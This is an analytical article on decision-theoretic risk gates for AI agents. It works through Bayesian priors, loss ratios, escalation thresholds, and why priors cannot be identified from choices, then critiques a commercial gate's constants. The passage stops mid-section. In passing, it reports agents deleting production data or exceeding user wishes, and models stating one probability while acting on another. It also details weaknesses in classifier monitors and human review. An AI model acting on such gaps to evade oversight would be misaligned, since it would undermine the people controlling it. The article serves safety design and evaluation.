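# Hand-set priors and loss functions in decision-theoretic AI risk gates

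## What a decision-theoretic risk gate computes

A risk gate is a rule that uses estimated risk to approve an AI system's action or the release of a whole system, deny it, or escalate the decision to a human reviewer. A gate is decision-theoretic when it combines numbers for how probable harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation is much older than AI agents. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) sets it out for accepting or rejecting a manufacturing process, and *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) uses it to decide whether to launch a tested policy or roll it back.

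The calculation has a new use with AI agents (language models that run commands, edit files and send messages through software tools), because some of their actions are hard to undo. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated its development databases from its production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. The incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes attempted migrations against a production database. A gate sits between the agent's request and its execution. The gate's arithmetic is short and easy to get right. Its inputs are harder to get right, and designers often choose them without data, without consulting experts systematically, and without testing what happens if they are wrong.

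### One request to delete a table

Suppose a coding agent is cleaning up after a data migration and asks to delete an old database table. The deletion is harmless unless a live service still reads from the table, in which case the service breaks and somebody has to rebuild the data. The gate must approve, deny or escalate the request without being able to check directly whether the table is still in use.

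The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of harm before considering the evidence in this particular case. A prior of 2%, for example, means that two of every 100 such requests would affect a table still in use.

The next input is evidence, in this example the verdict of a classifier, a second model that reads the request and either blocks it or lets it pass. The gate uses the likelihood of that verdict, meaning how probable it is if the action is harmful and how probable it is if the action is harmless. Anthropic published both figures for the classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. These figures cover agent actions in general, so applying them to table deletions is an assumption.

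Say the classifier lets this request pass. Out of 10,000 such requests, 200 would be harmful, and the classifier would pass 34 of them. The other 9,800 would be harmless, and it would pass about 9,761. So 34 of the 9,795 requests that pass are harmful, or 0.347%. This is the posterior, the probability of harm after Bayes' rule has combined the evidence with the prior:

posterior = (0.02 × 0.17) / (0.02 × 0.17 + 0.98 × 0.996) ≈ 0.00347

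To choose an action, the gate needs a loss function as well as probabilities. A loss function is a table or formula that gives a number for how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. The last column of the table below gives each action's expected loss, which is the average of its losses weighted by the probabilities of the states.

| Gate's action | Loss if the table is in use | Loss if the table is unused | Expected loss |
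|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $20,000 | $0 | $69 |
| Deny | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Escalate | $15 | $15 | $15 |

The $20,000 is the cost of a false approval, which lets a harmful action through, and the $50 is the cost of a false denial, which blocks a harmless one. The loss ratio is the first divided by the second, here 400. The $15 pays for a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Escalation has the lowest expected loss, so the gate escalates. If the classifier had blocked the request, the posterior would have been 81%. The expected cost would then be about $16,000 for approval and less than $10 for denial, so the gate would deny the request.

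The escalation row is calculated on the assumption that the reviewer always decides correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this assumption with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If the reviewer of the table deletion approved harmful requests at the same rate as these testers and never refused a harmless one, escalation would cost $15 plus 86.4% of the $69 that approval costs, or about $75. Denial, at $50, would then be the best choice.

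That figure is probably too pessimistic for a reviewer who sees one escalated deletion a week. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests fatigue. Still, the decision changed because of a number that was not in the loss table.

### Gates on actions and gates on releases

Several designs published in 2026 share a general form. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of harm times its impact times its exposure (how many assets or people the action affects), a formula the paper describes as schematic. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent act on a remembered fact only if the expected loss is below one limit and the probability of a serious loss is below another. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026)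 multiplies the probability that a tool call fails by the consequence of failure, adds penalties for checking, and chooses the option with the lowest total. The options include direct execution, verification, a sandbox and human approval.

Many gates work differently. The one in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds up points for the type of action, the resource and the agent's recent history. At its standard setting, it approves totals up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 and denies the rest. These totals are not probabilities, so the gate cannot use them to compute an expected loss. Designers also deliberately keep some rules out of the calculation. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), hard security requirements apply whatever the risk estimate, so a wrong estimate cannot authorise a forbidden action.

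All of these gates apply to single actions. A release gate applies to a bigger and rarer decision: whether a developer makes a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two reasons this decision is hard, which are uncertainty about downstream effects and the variety of ways to release a model.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the expected loss from AI misuse in cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They add up these differences and multiply the total by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for a public API, less for restricted access, and possibly more for open weights, which anyone can copy and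 modify. They say the result should inform where capability thresholds are set but does not determine release decisions.

At OpenAI, people weigh the probabilities and losses, and no published formula combines them. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deployment. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still calls this the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

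An action gate may handle thousands of similar requests a day, and many of the outcomes become known within hours, so its designer can estimate probabilities by counting past outcomes. The designer of a release gate has less data, because each model is released only once, there are few comparable cases, and the harm may come much later through the actions of third parties.

Zhao and colleagues study a case between these two, in which an agent already in service is changed, for example by giving it a new underlying model or a stricter gate. They replay logged episodes under the proposed change to find out how much of its risk they can determine from existing records. Some of the risk can't be determined this way. If the current gate never stops an episode, the logs contain no stops, and the organisation has to specify the loss from a stop.

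### Where a number can come from

A number in a gate can come from one of four sources: measured outcomes, expert elicitation, an openly stated value judgement, or a default.

The classifier's error rates in the table example are measured, as are the failure probabilities that Wang and colleagues fit to recorded outcomes and then correct against further cases. Measurement is the best source for a probability, but a measured number can still change. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions. In the later test with planted commands, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, a miss rate of 11%. If 11% replaces 17% in the table example, with the inattentive reviewer and everything else unchanged, the expected losses become $45 for approval, $50 for denial and $54 for escalation, so the gate now approves. Both miss rates were measured on the same product, but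 on different sets of actions and at different times, and they lead to opposite decisions about the same table.

When outcomes are too rare to count, a designer can use elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or values from people. Unlike an informal guess, elicitation leaves a record of who answered, what they were asked and how their answers were combined. Anterola and colleagues compared their main attack pathway with nine published scenarios, and a human expert panel had validated the estimates of AI's contribution in only one of the nine. They call their own values "author-calibrated priors" and want a mature version of the model to replace them with elicited estimates, incident data and audited measurements.

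A value judgement is someone's assessment of how bad an outcome is. In the framework of Zhao and colleagues, the organisation running the agent declares that a stopped episode counts as a failed task and that any harm done before the stop is still counted. Another organisation could reasonably declare something else. The number assigned to an outcome is respectable because a named party chose it and anyone affected can see it and object.

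The remaining values are defaults, which ship with the software or let the simulation run. *KYA* (2026), a trust-scoring system for agents, has default risk weights that its developers drew from governance literature, internal attack exercises and expert judgment. They write, "We do not claim the defaults are optimal", and name calibration against field data as the most important work still to do. Zhang and colleagues calibrate their failure probabilities in a simulator but acknowledge that they assume a constant for the effectiveness of each safeguard. For example, they assume that human approval leaves 4% of the original failures. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The two settings differ a good deal, and a specialist reviewing irreversible transfers should do better than a tired developer clicking through prompts. But a gate that relies on human approval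 works very differently at 4% than at 86%, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

A hand-set parameter is a number that the designer chose without fitting it to data or eliciting it by a documented procedure. Defaults are usually hand-set, and so are many value judgements. In the table example, the 2% prior and all three dollar amounts are hand-set.

### What a correct formula guarantees

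The rule "choose the action with the lowest expected loss" is logically valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as its inputs. If the prior in the table example is lowered from 2% to 0.2%, with the classifier's miss rate back at 17%, the posterior falls to 0.034%. Approval then costs about $7 in expectation, and the gate approves the deletion whether the reviewer is perfect or inattentive. The derivation is the same for both priors, so checking it for errors can't show whether one request in fifty or one in five hundred is harmful.

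A proof that a gate minimises expected loss applies only to the decision rule, so evidence about the deployed gate has to come from elsewhere.

Hand-set numbers are a legitimate starting point, because a new gate has no record of outcomes. Leaving the prior unwritten still involves an assumption about how common harm is, even if the gate simply approves everything until harm occurs. Some hand-set numbers also barely matter. When the classifier blocks the table deletion, approval would still have the highest expected loss even if the $20,000 were a hundred times too high.

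Anterola and colleagues report the same pattern on a far larger scale. Their model starts from an estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm from publicly releasing a model that can complete a simulated network attack from start to finish exceeds their $1 billion benchmark. Their verdict on release to vetted users, however, depends on the values they chose, and hand-set values do damage in such cases if nobody has checked whether they change the decision.

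Different kinds of numbers need different checks, and designers can check a probability against outcomes. If a gate assigns a 10% probability of harm to many requests, about 10% of them should turn out harmful, a property called calibration. A model's raw scores aren't automatically calibrated. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies when a small model should hand a task to a stronger one, and insists that designers learn the probability of success from labelled outcomes, because a model can be confidently wrong. Setting the losses correctly doesn't fix a bad probability. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves, for a simple choice between acting and asking a human, that expected loss rises with the size of any constant bias in the agent's estimate of its own correctness, even when the agent uses the ideal cut-off.

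Data can settle only part of a loss function. Records can show what it costs to restore a database table, but not how many minutes of a developer's waiting are worth one customer's lost order, or whether the customer's loss should be counted at all. Wang and colleagues write that the loss function "encodes whose costs count and how much" and that a hand-supplied one needs documentation and audit. They fit some of their loss weights to simulator data, but the simulators do not score reputational damage or delayed effects, so the fitted weights omit both. Justifying a loss requires stating who bears it, who chose the figure, and on what authority.

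The gate multiplies probabilities by losses, so their effects on its decisions are hard to separate afterwards. When harm is rare, a probability of harm ten times too low and a false-approval loss ten times too high almost cancel, and neither error is visible in the gate's decisions.

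## How losses set the threshold and trade off against the prior

The losses determine in advance the probability of harm at which the best action changes. For each request, the gate then only has to compare the posterior with that threshold, rather than calculate every expected loss.

### The rule for two actions

Take a gate that can only approve or deny, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Write p for the posterior probability of harm, A for the cost of a false approval and D for the cost of a false denial. Approval costs A when the action is harmful, so its expected loss is pA. Denial costs D when the action is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)D. Approval is better when

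pA < (1 − p)D, which is the same as p / (1 − p) < D / A

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of harm. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. So the gate should approve when the odds of harm are below the loss from a false denial divided by the loss from a false approval. As a probability, the threshold is 1 / (1 + loss ratio). *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* derives the same threshold for factory processes. In the table-deletion example, the loss ratio was 400, so the threshold is 1/401, or 0.249%. The posterior of 0.347% is above it, so denial had the lower expected loss.

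Medical researchers use the same formula in reverse, to infer losses from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports results at several thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to loss ratios from 19:1 to about 2.3:1.

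Any gate with a probability threshold therefore has a loss ratio, even if nobody wrote one down. A gate that denies above 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. So does a factory that approves a process whenever its measured quality index meets the requirement. With a loss ratio of 100, the index would have to exceed the requirement by about 2.3 standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error).

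### What matters in the loss table

Only the ratio D/A appears in the rule, so multiplying all the losses by a positive constant doesn't change the decision. A designer can enter them in dollars, cents or minutes of lost work. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the decision either, because it only moves the baseline. A table with two actions and two states has four entries, but they affect the decision only through D/A.

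This means that a faulty table can still lead to correct decisions. Elkan criticises the table supplied with a German credit dataset, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. Refusing a customer leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two refusal entries should be equal. A consistent table would set both to 0 and enter the repaid loan as a gain of 1. The original table gets the bank's total gains and losses wrong, but both tables lead to the same lending decisions because in each one the wrong choice costs 5 more than the right one for a defaulter and 1 more for a customer who would repay.

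Using a single threshold for all requests also means assuming they all have the same loss ratio. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and gains $20 if it refuses one. It earns 2% if it approves a legitimate payment and loses $20 if it refuses one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above 2%.

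### Two thresholds once the gate can escalate

Now let the gate escalate at a fixed review cost R, to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Approval beats escalation when pA < R, and denial beats escalation when (1 − p)D < R. So the gate should:

- approve if p < R / A
- deny if p > 1 − R / D
- escalate in between

For the table deletion, with a $15 review, the gate escalates between the thresholds of 0.075% and 70%. This range exists only if the review price R is less than AD / (A + D), which is $49.88 here. Above that price, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth consulting.

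The loss ratio alone no longer determines the decision. Multiplying all three losses by ten still leaves the thresholds unchanged, but multiplying only the two error losses by ten moves them to 0.0075% and 97%. A designer who inflates the error losses to be safe, but not the loss assigned to review, will send many more requests to reviewers.

If the reviewer refuses only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and never refuses a harmless one, escalating has a lower expected loss than approving only when the probability of harm is above 0.55%, and a lower expected loss than denying only when it is below 0.20%. No probability satisfies both conditions, so the gate should never escalate. The reviewer would have to refuse about 30% of harmful requests for a $15 review to be worth buying at any probability of harm.

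Shaikh derives a threshold for a different arrangement, in which a small model can hand the task to a stronger model that may also fail. At the last step, the small model should hand over when its probability of success is below the stronger model's probability of success minus the ratio of the handover fee to the loss from failure. If the stronger model succeeds 95% of the time and the fee is 2% of the loss, the threshold is 93%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because handing over then also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

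In all of these formulas, the reviewer's reliability is a constant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. The gate's threshold determines how fast they accumulate, so a designer can't choose the threshold without estimating how many requests will arrive.

### The odds form

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of harm after the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the action is harmful divided by its probability if the action is harmless. Putting this into the two-action rule gives a single test. Approve when

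prior odds × likelihood ratio × loss ratio < 1

When the classifier passes the table deletion, the product is 0.0204 × 0.171 × 400 = 1.39, so denial has a lower expected loss than approval. When it blocks the request, the likelihood ratio is 207.5 and the product is about 1,690.

The likelihood ratio changes from request to request, while the prior odds and the loss ratio stay fixed. These two affect the decision only through their product, so a designer can raise one and lower the other by the same factor without changing any decision.

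A gate with a 1% prior and a loss ratio of 100:1 makes the same decisions as a gate with a 10% prior and a loss ratio of about 9.1:1 (exactly 100/11). The prior odds are 1/99 and 1/9, and multiplying each by its loss ratio gives 1.01. Both gates therefore approve when the likelihood ratio is below 0.99 and deny when it is above.

| Likelihood ratio | Posterior with 1% prior | Posterior with 10% prior | Decision of both gates |
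|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.17% | 1.9% | Approve |
| 0.95 | 0.95% | 9.5% | Approve |
| 1.05 | 1.05% | 10.4% | Deny |
| 207.5 | 68% | 96% | Deny |

The posteriors differ by up to a factor of eleven, but so do the odds at which the gates switch. As a result, the two gates make the same decision in every possible case, and even a million logged decisions cannot show whether a gate's prior is right.

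### How tuning hides an error

Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and the right loss ratio is 9.1:1, but the designer enters a prior of 1%. The gate then approves anything with a likelihood ratio below about 10.9, and harmful actions get through. The team responds by raising the loss ratio until the incident rate looks acceptable, which happens at 100:1. With both numbers wrong, the gate now makes the same decisions that the correct numbers would have produced.

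Correcting the prior without adjusting the loss ratio can make the gate worse, even when the new prior is accurate. Suppose a later audit measures the share of harmful requests, and an engineer raises the prior from 1% to 10% but leaves the loss ratio at 100:1. The gate will then deny every request with a likelihood ratio above 0.09, including those that Anthropic's classifier passes, whose likelihood ratio is 0.17.

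People who train classifiers sometimes make this trade on purpose. A theorem of Elkan's implies that if the training set keeps only one in every hundred harmless examples, a classifier that decides at a probability of 50% will behave as if it had a 100:1 loss ratio. The losses are then hidden in the prior. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the losses afterwards. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* supports that advice. Logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data were no better at ranking patients by risk, and they strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, especially when that outcome was very rare.

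### Why choices do not reveal a prior

Decision theorists studied this problem in people long before AI gates existed. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms acts as if maximising expected utility (utility is loss with the sign reversed) under a single prior. The statistician Herman Rubin published a weaker set of axioms in 1987. According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), Rubin sought a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour but arrived at Bayesian behaviour again, except that the prior could no longer be separated from the utility.

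Rubin's axioms describe which options a person picks from any set, including random mixtures of options. Roughly, the person must be able to choose from small sets, keep the same choice when unchosen options disappear, and decide each problem independently when problems arrive at random. Two further axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity. These five axioms yield a utility function for each state of the world, with an arbitrary zero and unit. A sixth axiom links the states and is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who prefers an option in every state also prefers it without knowing the state.

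The overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in the separate states. Each weight is the state's probability times the scale of utility in that state, and the axioms determine only the product. Rubin compared the states to members of a group. There is no agreed way to measure one person's utility in another's units, and the axioms provide none for states. He didn't regard this as a defect, because a person can behave coherently without separating the probability from the scale.

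Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a recipe for producing as many equivalent priors as one likes. Multiply the probability of a state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Applied to the table deletion, the recipe turns the 2% prior into a 10% prior by dividing the losses in the "in use" column by 5.44:

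| Gate's action | Loss if the table is in use | Loss if the table is unused | Expected loss after the classifier passes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $3,673 | $0 | $68.37 |
| Deny | $0 | $50 | $49.07 |
| Escalate | $2.76 | $15 | $14.77 |

The expected losses are all about 1.5% lower than with the original numbers, so their order is the same. It would also be the same for any other evidence.

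### The assumption that restores a unique prior

Nobody would write that table, because it puts the cost of a review at $2.76 in one state and $15 in the other. This objection assumes that the same consequence has the same value in every state, which economists call state-independent utility. That assumption restores a unique prior. If a review costs $15 in both states and a false denial costs $50, the gate must switch from escalating to denying at a posterior of 70%. Anyone who observes how strong the evidence is at that switch can work back to the prior.

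The assumption of state independence is hard to test, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example involving two currencies. In a simplified version with two states, a person is indifferent between receiving a dollar in state 1 and a dollar in state 2. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person in both states will conclude that the person gives each state a probability of 50%. But suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in state 1 and 150 yen in state 2. An observer who assumes that the yen has constant value will conclude from the same choices that the probabilities are 60% and 40%. Both observers have assumed state independence, and no one can tell from the choices which of them is right.

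Karni makes the same complaint about Savage's theory, whose unique prior depends on a convention that doesn't affect choice. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the convention arbitrary and untestable. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an early version of Elias Tsakas's work on the problem, covers the case closest to a gate, with only two states. If utilities can depend on the state, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can fit the same choices.

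Savage knew about the difficulty and wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from their correspondence, in which a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, so the bets she accepts on his recovery don't reveal the 10%. Tsakas proposes asking her about something she has no stake in once his recovery is settled, such as whether he received a trial drug or a placebo. She answers once supposing that he recovered and once supposing that he did not. Her answers, combined with the known chance of receiving the placebo, determine her belief about the recovery.

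Other remedies also need more than ordinary choices. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) recover a unique utility by having the decision-maker rank policies across different populations, for example when a budget covers only one of two cities. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that an analyst can recover even a mistaken prior from decisions in a benchmark case, but only after recovering the utilities.

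For a gate, the assumption is often reasonable when the losses are cash payments. It is weaker when the loss is a reviewer's time. When a live service depends on the table, the reviewers are also the people who keep that service running, so their time may be worth more.

Even where the assumption holds, separating beliefs from utilities can take an impractical amount of data. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated choices from known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover both. The method accurately recovered how closely the choices followed expected utility, but it left the beliefs and utilities very uncertain. Replacing some of the choices with choices between gambles at stated odds, which depend only on utilities, narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%.

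An auditor can read a gate's prior and losses in its configuration file instead of inferring them, but the file doesn't show whether they are justified. Designers often defend these numbers by showing that the gate agrees with expert reviewers, or adjust them until it does. For a gate that only approves or denies, even perfect agreement would support only the product of the prior odds and the loss ratio, not either factor separately.

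An experimenter can measure a model's threshold better by controlling the probability directly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and inferred each model's threshold from when it escalated. They then withheld the accuracy figure and used the change in escalation to estimate how accurate each model thought it was. The fitted thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100% and were largely unrelated to the self-estimates, which ranged from 76% to 97%. Actual accuracies were 75% to 80%. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated most of the time, so its escalation rate alone would have made it look unsure of itself.

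### Checking the prior against outcomes

Counting harmful requests is a simpler way to choose between a 1% prior and a 10% prior. Among 10,000 requests, the first implies about 100 harmful ones and the second about 1,000, so investigating a few hundred randomly chosen requests would normally show which prior is closer. This limits what the theorems imply for gates, because they concern what an observer can infer from choices, and outcomes are a separate kind of evidence. Karni's recipe produces a 10% prior that leads to the same decisions as the 2% prior, but if two tables in a hundred are in use, the 10% prior is wrong.

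The count has to include requests that the gate denied. Those actions have no outcome to observe, so somebody has to investigate whether they would have done harm. Approved requests alone are a biased sample, because the gate selected them for evidence that they were less likely to be harmful. They can still be informative if the gate has logged its posteriors. Among 1,000 approved requests with a likelihood ratio of 0.17, the 1% prior predicts about two harmful actions and the 10% prior predicts about 19.

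Common evaluation methods would miss the difference between the two gates, because a score computed from approvals and denials alone would be identical for both. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most relied on scores at a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases. They recommend measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), which would differ between the gates.

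A language model that both estimates the probability and chooses the action may state one probability and act on another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives a test for this. Among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the model's action should not help predict the outcome. If approved actions in that group turn out harmful less often than denied ones, the stated probability isn't the one the model used to decide, and we learn little about its decisions by checking that probability's calibration.

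Outcomes cannot validate the loss ratio in this way. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes this point about medicine and prefers net benefit, a measure that requires the user to supply a threshold, and therefore a loss ratio, from outside the data. But once a count has settled the prior, the operator can use the gate's past decisions to work out what loss ratio it has been applying. If 10% of requests turn out to be harmful, the gate with the 1% prior has been treating a false approval as 9.1 times as bad as a false denial, although its loss table sets the ratio at 100. The operator can then ask the people who bear those losses whether they accept a ratio of 9.1.

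## A published agent gate recomputed from its own constants

The Agentic Reliability Framework (ARF) is a commercial risk gate for AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure. When an agent asks to create a resource, grant access or change a configuration, ARF recommends approving, denying or escalating the request. The engine is closed, but the *Governance Loop* page of its public specification gives the loss formulas and a default value for every constant in them, which is enough to work out by hand what the gate would do.

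ARF is a small project, so its numbers are not evidence of common practice. The founder, Juan Petter, tells potential customers in the slide deck *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* that he works with every pilot himself. The *Agentic-Reliability-Framework-API* repository lists one contributor and no likes, and ARF AI's demos return only mock data. Even so, the front page of the specification describes ARF as "provably safe, mathematically grounded governance".

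### The three losses

The gate starts with hard policy rules and denies any request that breaks one, whatever the risk estimate. This is a good design. The default rules in the project's web API forbid dropping a database (petter2025, *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, 2026).

For requests that break no rule, the engine computes three losses. With the default constants they are:

| Gate's action | Loss |
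|---|---|
| Approve | 10 × risk + 5 × business impact + 2 × forecast risk + 5 × variance |
| Deny | 8 × (1 − risk) + 3 × opportunity value |
| Escalate | 2 + 4 × uncertainty |

Risk is the estimated probability that the action fails. Business impact is an estimate of lost revenue, forecast risk is a score for the service's expected health, and variance measures uncertainty in the failure rate. Opportunity value is what the action would be worth, and defaults to 0. Uncertainty is a separate score from 0 to 1.

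A false approval has a loss of 10, a false denial 8 and a review 2. If the other terms are zero, the gate approves when the risk is below 0.20 (2/10) and denies when it is above 0.75 (1 − 2/8).

These limits are very close to a rule that the project published separately. In its README, *Agentic Reliability Framework*, the gate approves below 0.2, denies above 0.8 and otherwise escalates. ARF's *Bayesian Risk Scoring Demo* uses the same two numbers. Yet ARF's developers write that the engine "never uses fixed probability thresholds", and in ARF's *Design & Architectural Decisions* they call the loss rule "strictly more expressive" than such thresholds. It is more expressive when the extra terms vary, but when they are zero it is itself a pair of fixed thresholds and differs from the README's rule only for risks between 0.75 and 0.80. Raising the loss for a false denial from 8 to 10 would remove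 that difference.

ARF's developers say that the constants reflect real business trade-offs, and that they gave a false approval a higher loss than a false denial to penalise it more. But the approval limit depends only on the 10 and the 2, so setting the loss for a false denial at 8 instead of 10 doesn't move any requests from approval to review. It only makes the gate quicker to deny.

The loss ratio is 10/8, or 1.25, for every action, whether it changes a test environment or production. Without a reviewer, a gate with that ratio would approve any action with a failure probability below 44%. The specification gives no source for the 10 or the 8. Customers can override these constants, but that helps only if they have better values.

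The business-impact term could make costly failures count for more if it were multiplied by the probability of failure. ARF instead adds it directly to the approval loss, so it penalizes approval even for an action that can't fail. Once the estimated revenue loss exceeds 0.4, the term alone is larger than the loss of 2 assigned to a review, and with zero uncertainty the gate approves nothing. The specification doesn't give the unit, but if it is dollars, an estimated loss of 41 cents is enough. The estimate is calculated from the service's current latency, error rate and throughput, not from the action the agent proposes.

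### The first database change

ARF's *Mathematical Foundations* gives each category of action a Beta prior, a two-parameter distribution over possible failure rates. The engine adds 1 to the first parameter after each failure and 1 to the second after each success. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. For database changes, the prior is Beta(1.5, 8), with a mean of 1.5 / 9.5, or 0.158.

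The developers call this prior pessimistic and intend it to ensure safe early decisions. But its mean failure probability of 0.158 is below the approval limit of 0.20. The prior's variance of 0.0127 adds 0.06 to the loss from approval, which brings it to 1.64, compared with 2 for escalation and 6.74 for denial. The gate therefore approves the first database change without a review, even though the prior implies that roughly one change in six will fail.

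Other settings can prevent this. The engine multiplies the risk by a context factor, and a factor of about 1.25 would push the request into review, but the specification doesn't give the factor's values. The optional uncertainty step, if it is on, forces escalation when the gate has no history. ARF's developers also mention escalating when the 90% interval for the risk is too wide, for example wider than 0.3. The interval for Beta(1.5, 8) is just over 0.3 wide, so this rule would escalate the first database change, but the rule is missing from ARF's published order of decisions.

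Another option, off by default, replaces the expected loss from approval with the average loss over the worst 5% of failure rates drawn from the Beta distribution. For this prior, those failure rates average about 0.45, so the loss from approval would be about 4.6 and the gate would escalate.

ARF's developers call their priors "expert-elicited" in one place and hardcoded in another. Both could be true if someone elicited the numbers and then typed them in. But the specification lists no experts, questions or method of combining answers, and without such a record the 1.5 and the 8 are hand-set parameters.

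### Uncertainty makes escalation more expensive

The uncertainty score combines three signals, each between 0 and 1:

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − hallucination risk) × (1 − forecast uncertainty) × (1 − data sparsity)

The gate multiplies this score by 4 and adds it to the loss from escalation. The less information the engine has, the higher the calculated loss from escalation, and the more risk it allows without review. A separate rule forces escalation when the score exceeds 0.5.

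| Uncertainty | Loss from escalation | Approve below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.5 | Not used | Never | Never |

The gate approves an action with a 39% chance of failing when uncertainty is 0.50, but escalates every action when uncertainty is 0.51. ARF's developers write that the engine uses uncertainty "to escalate, not to guess", but below 0.5 the formula does the opposite.

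If the charge is justified because reviewers also make more mistakes on uncertain cases, making a review worth less, then forcing a review on the most uncertain cases makes no sense. Adding 4 × uncertainty to approval and denial instead of escalation would fix the problem. As uncertainty rose to 0.5, the approval limit would fall from 0.20 to 0 and the denial limit would rise from 0.75 to 1, so the gate would escalate everything at exactly the point where the separate rule takes over. ARF correctly adds the variance term to approval, but for the first database change that term is only 0.06.

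The data sparsity signal is exp(−0.05 × number of history entries), which starts at 1 and falls as the history grows. If the other two signals are zero, the gate escalates everything until it has 14 entries. The approval limit is then at its highest, just under 0.40, and it falls to 0.22 by 60 entries. The gate therefore allows the most risk right after the forced reviews end, when it has the shortest record of acting without them.

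Forecasts have a similar effect. Suppose every forecast rates the service's condition as critical, which counts as 0.95. At full confidence, forecast risk adds 1.9 to the approval loss, and the gate approves only below a risk of 0.01. The engine multiplies forecast risk by confidence, so at 60% confidence it adds only 1.14. Forecast uncertainty also rises to 0.4, which raises the escalation loss to 3.6. Both changes favour approval, and the gate now approves below a risk of 0.246. A less certain warning should make the gate somewhat less cautious, but not more permissive than it would be with no warning.

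When a signal is unavailable, ARF counts it as zero. A missing history therefore gives a data sparsity of 0, as if the engine had all the data it needed, whereas an empty history gives 1. Likewise, if nobody has configured the language model that measures hallucination risk, or if the computation fails, petter2025's published API code for repairing services sets the signal to 0.0 and still chooses an action.

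Because of the misplaced charge, a zero returns the approval limit to 0.20 rather than raising it. The zero does harm by preventing the forced escalation. If the probe crashes on a request whose hallucination risk of 0.6 would have sent it to a human, the gate decides on the risk score alone. A safer default would be to escalate whenever an expected signal is missing.

### Smoothing hides a sudden jump in risk

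The engine doesn't put the latest risk estimate directly into the loss formulas. For each component (the affected service, for example), it keeps a running average:

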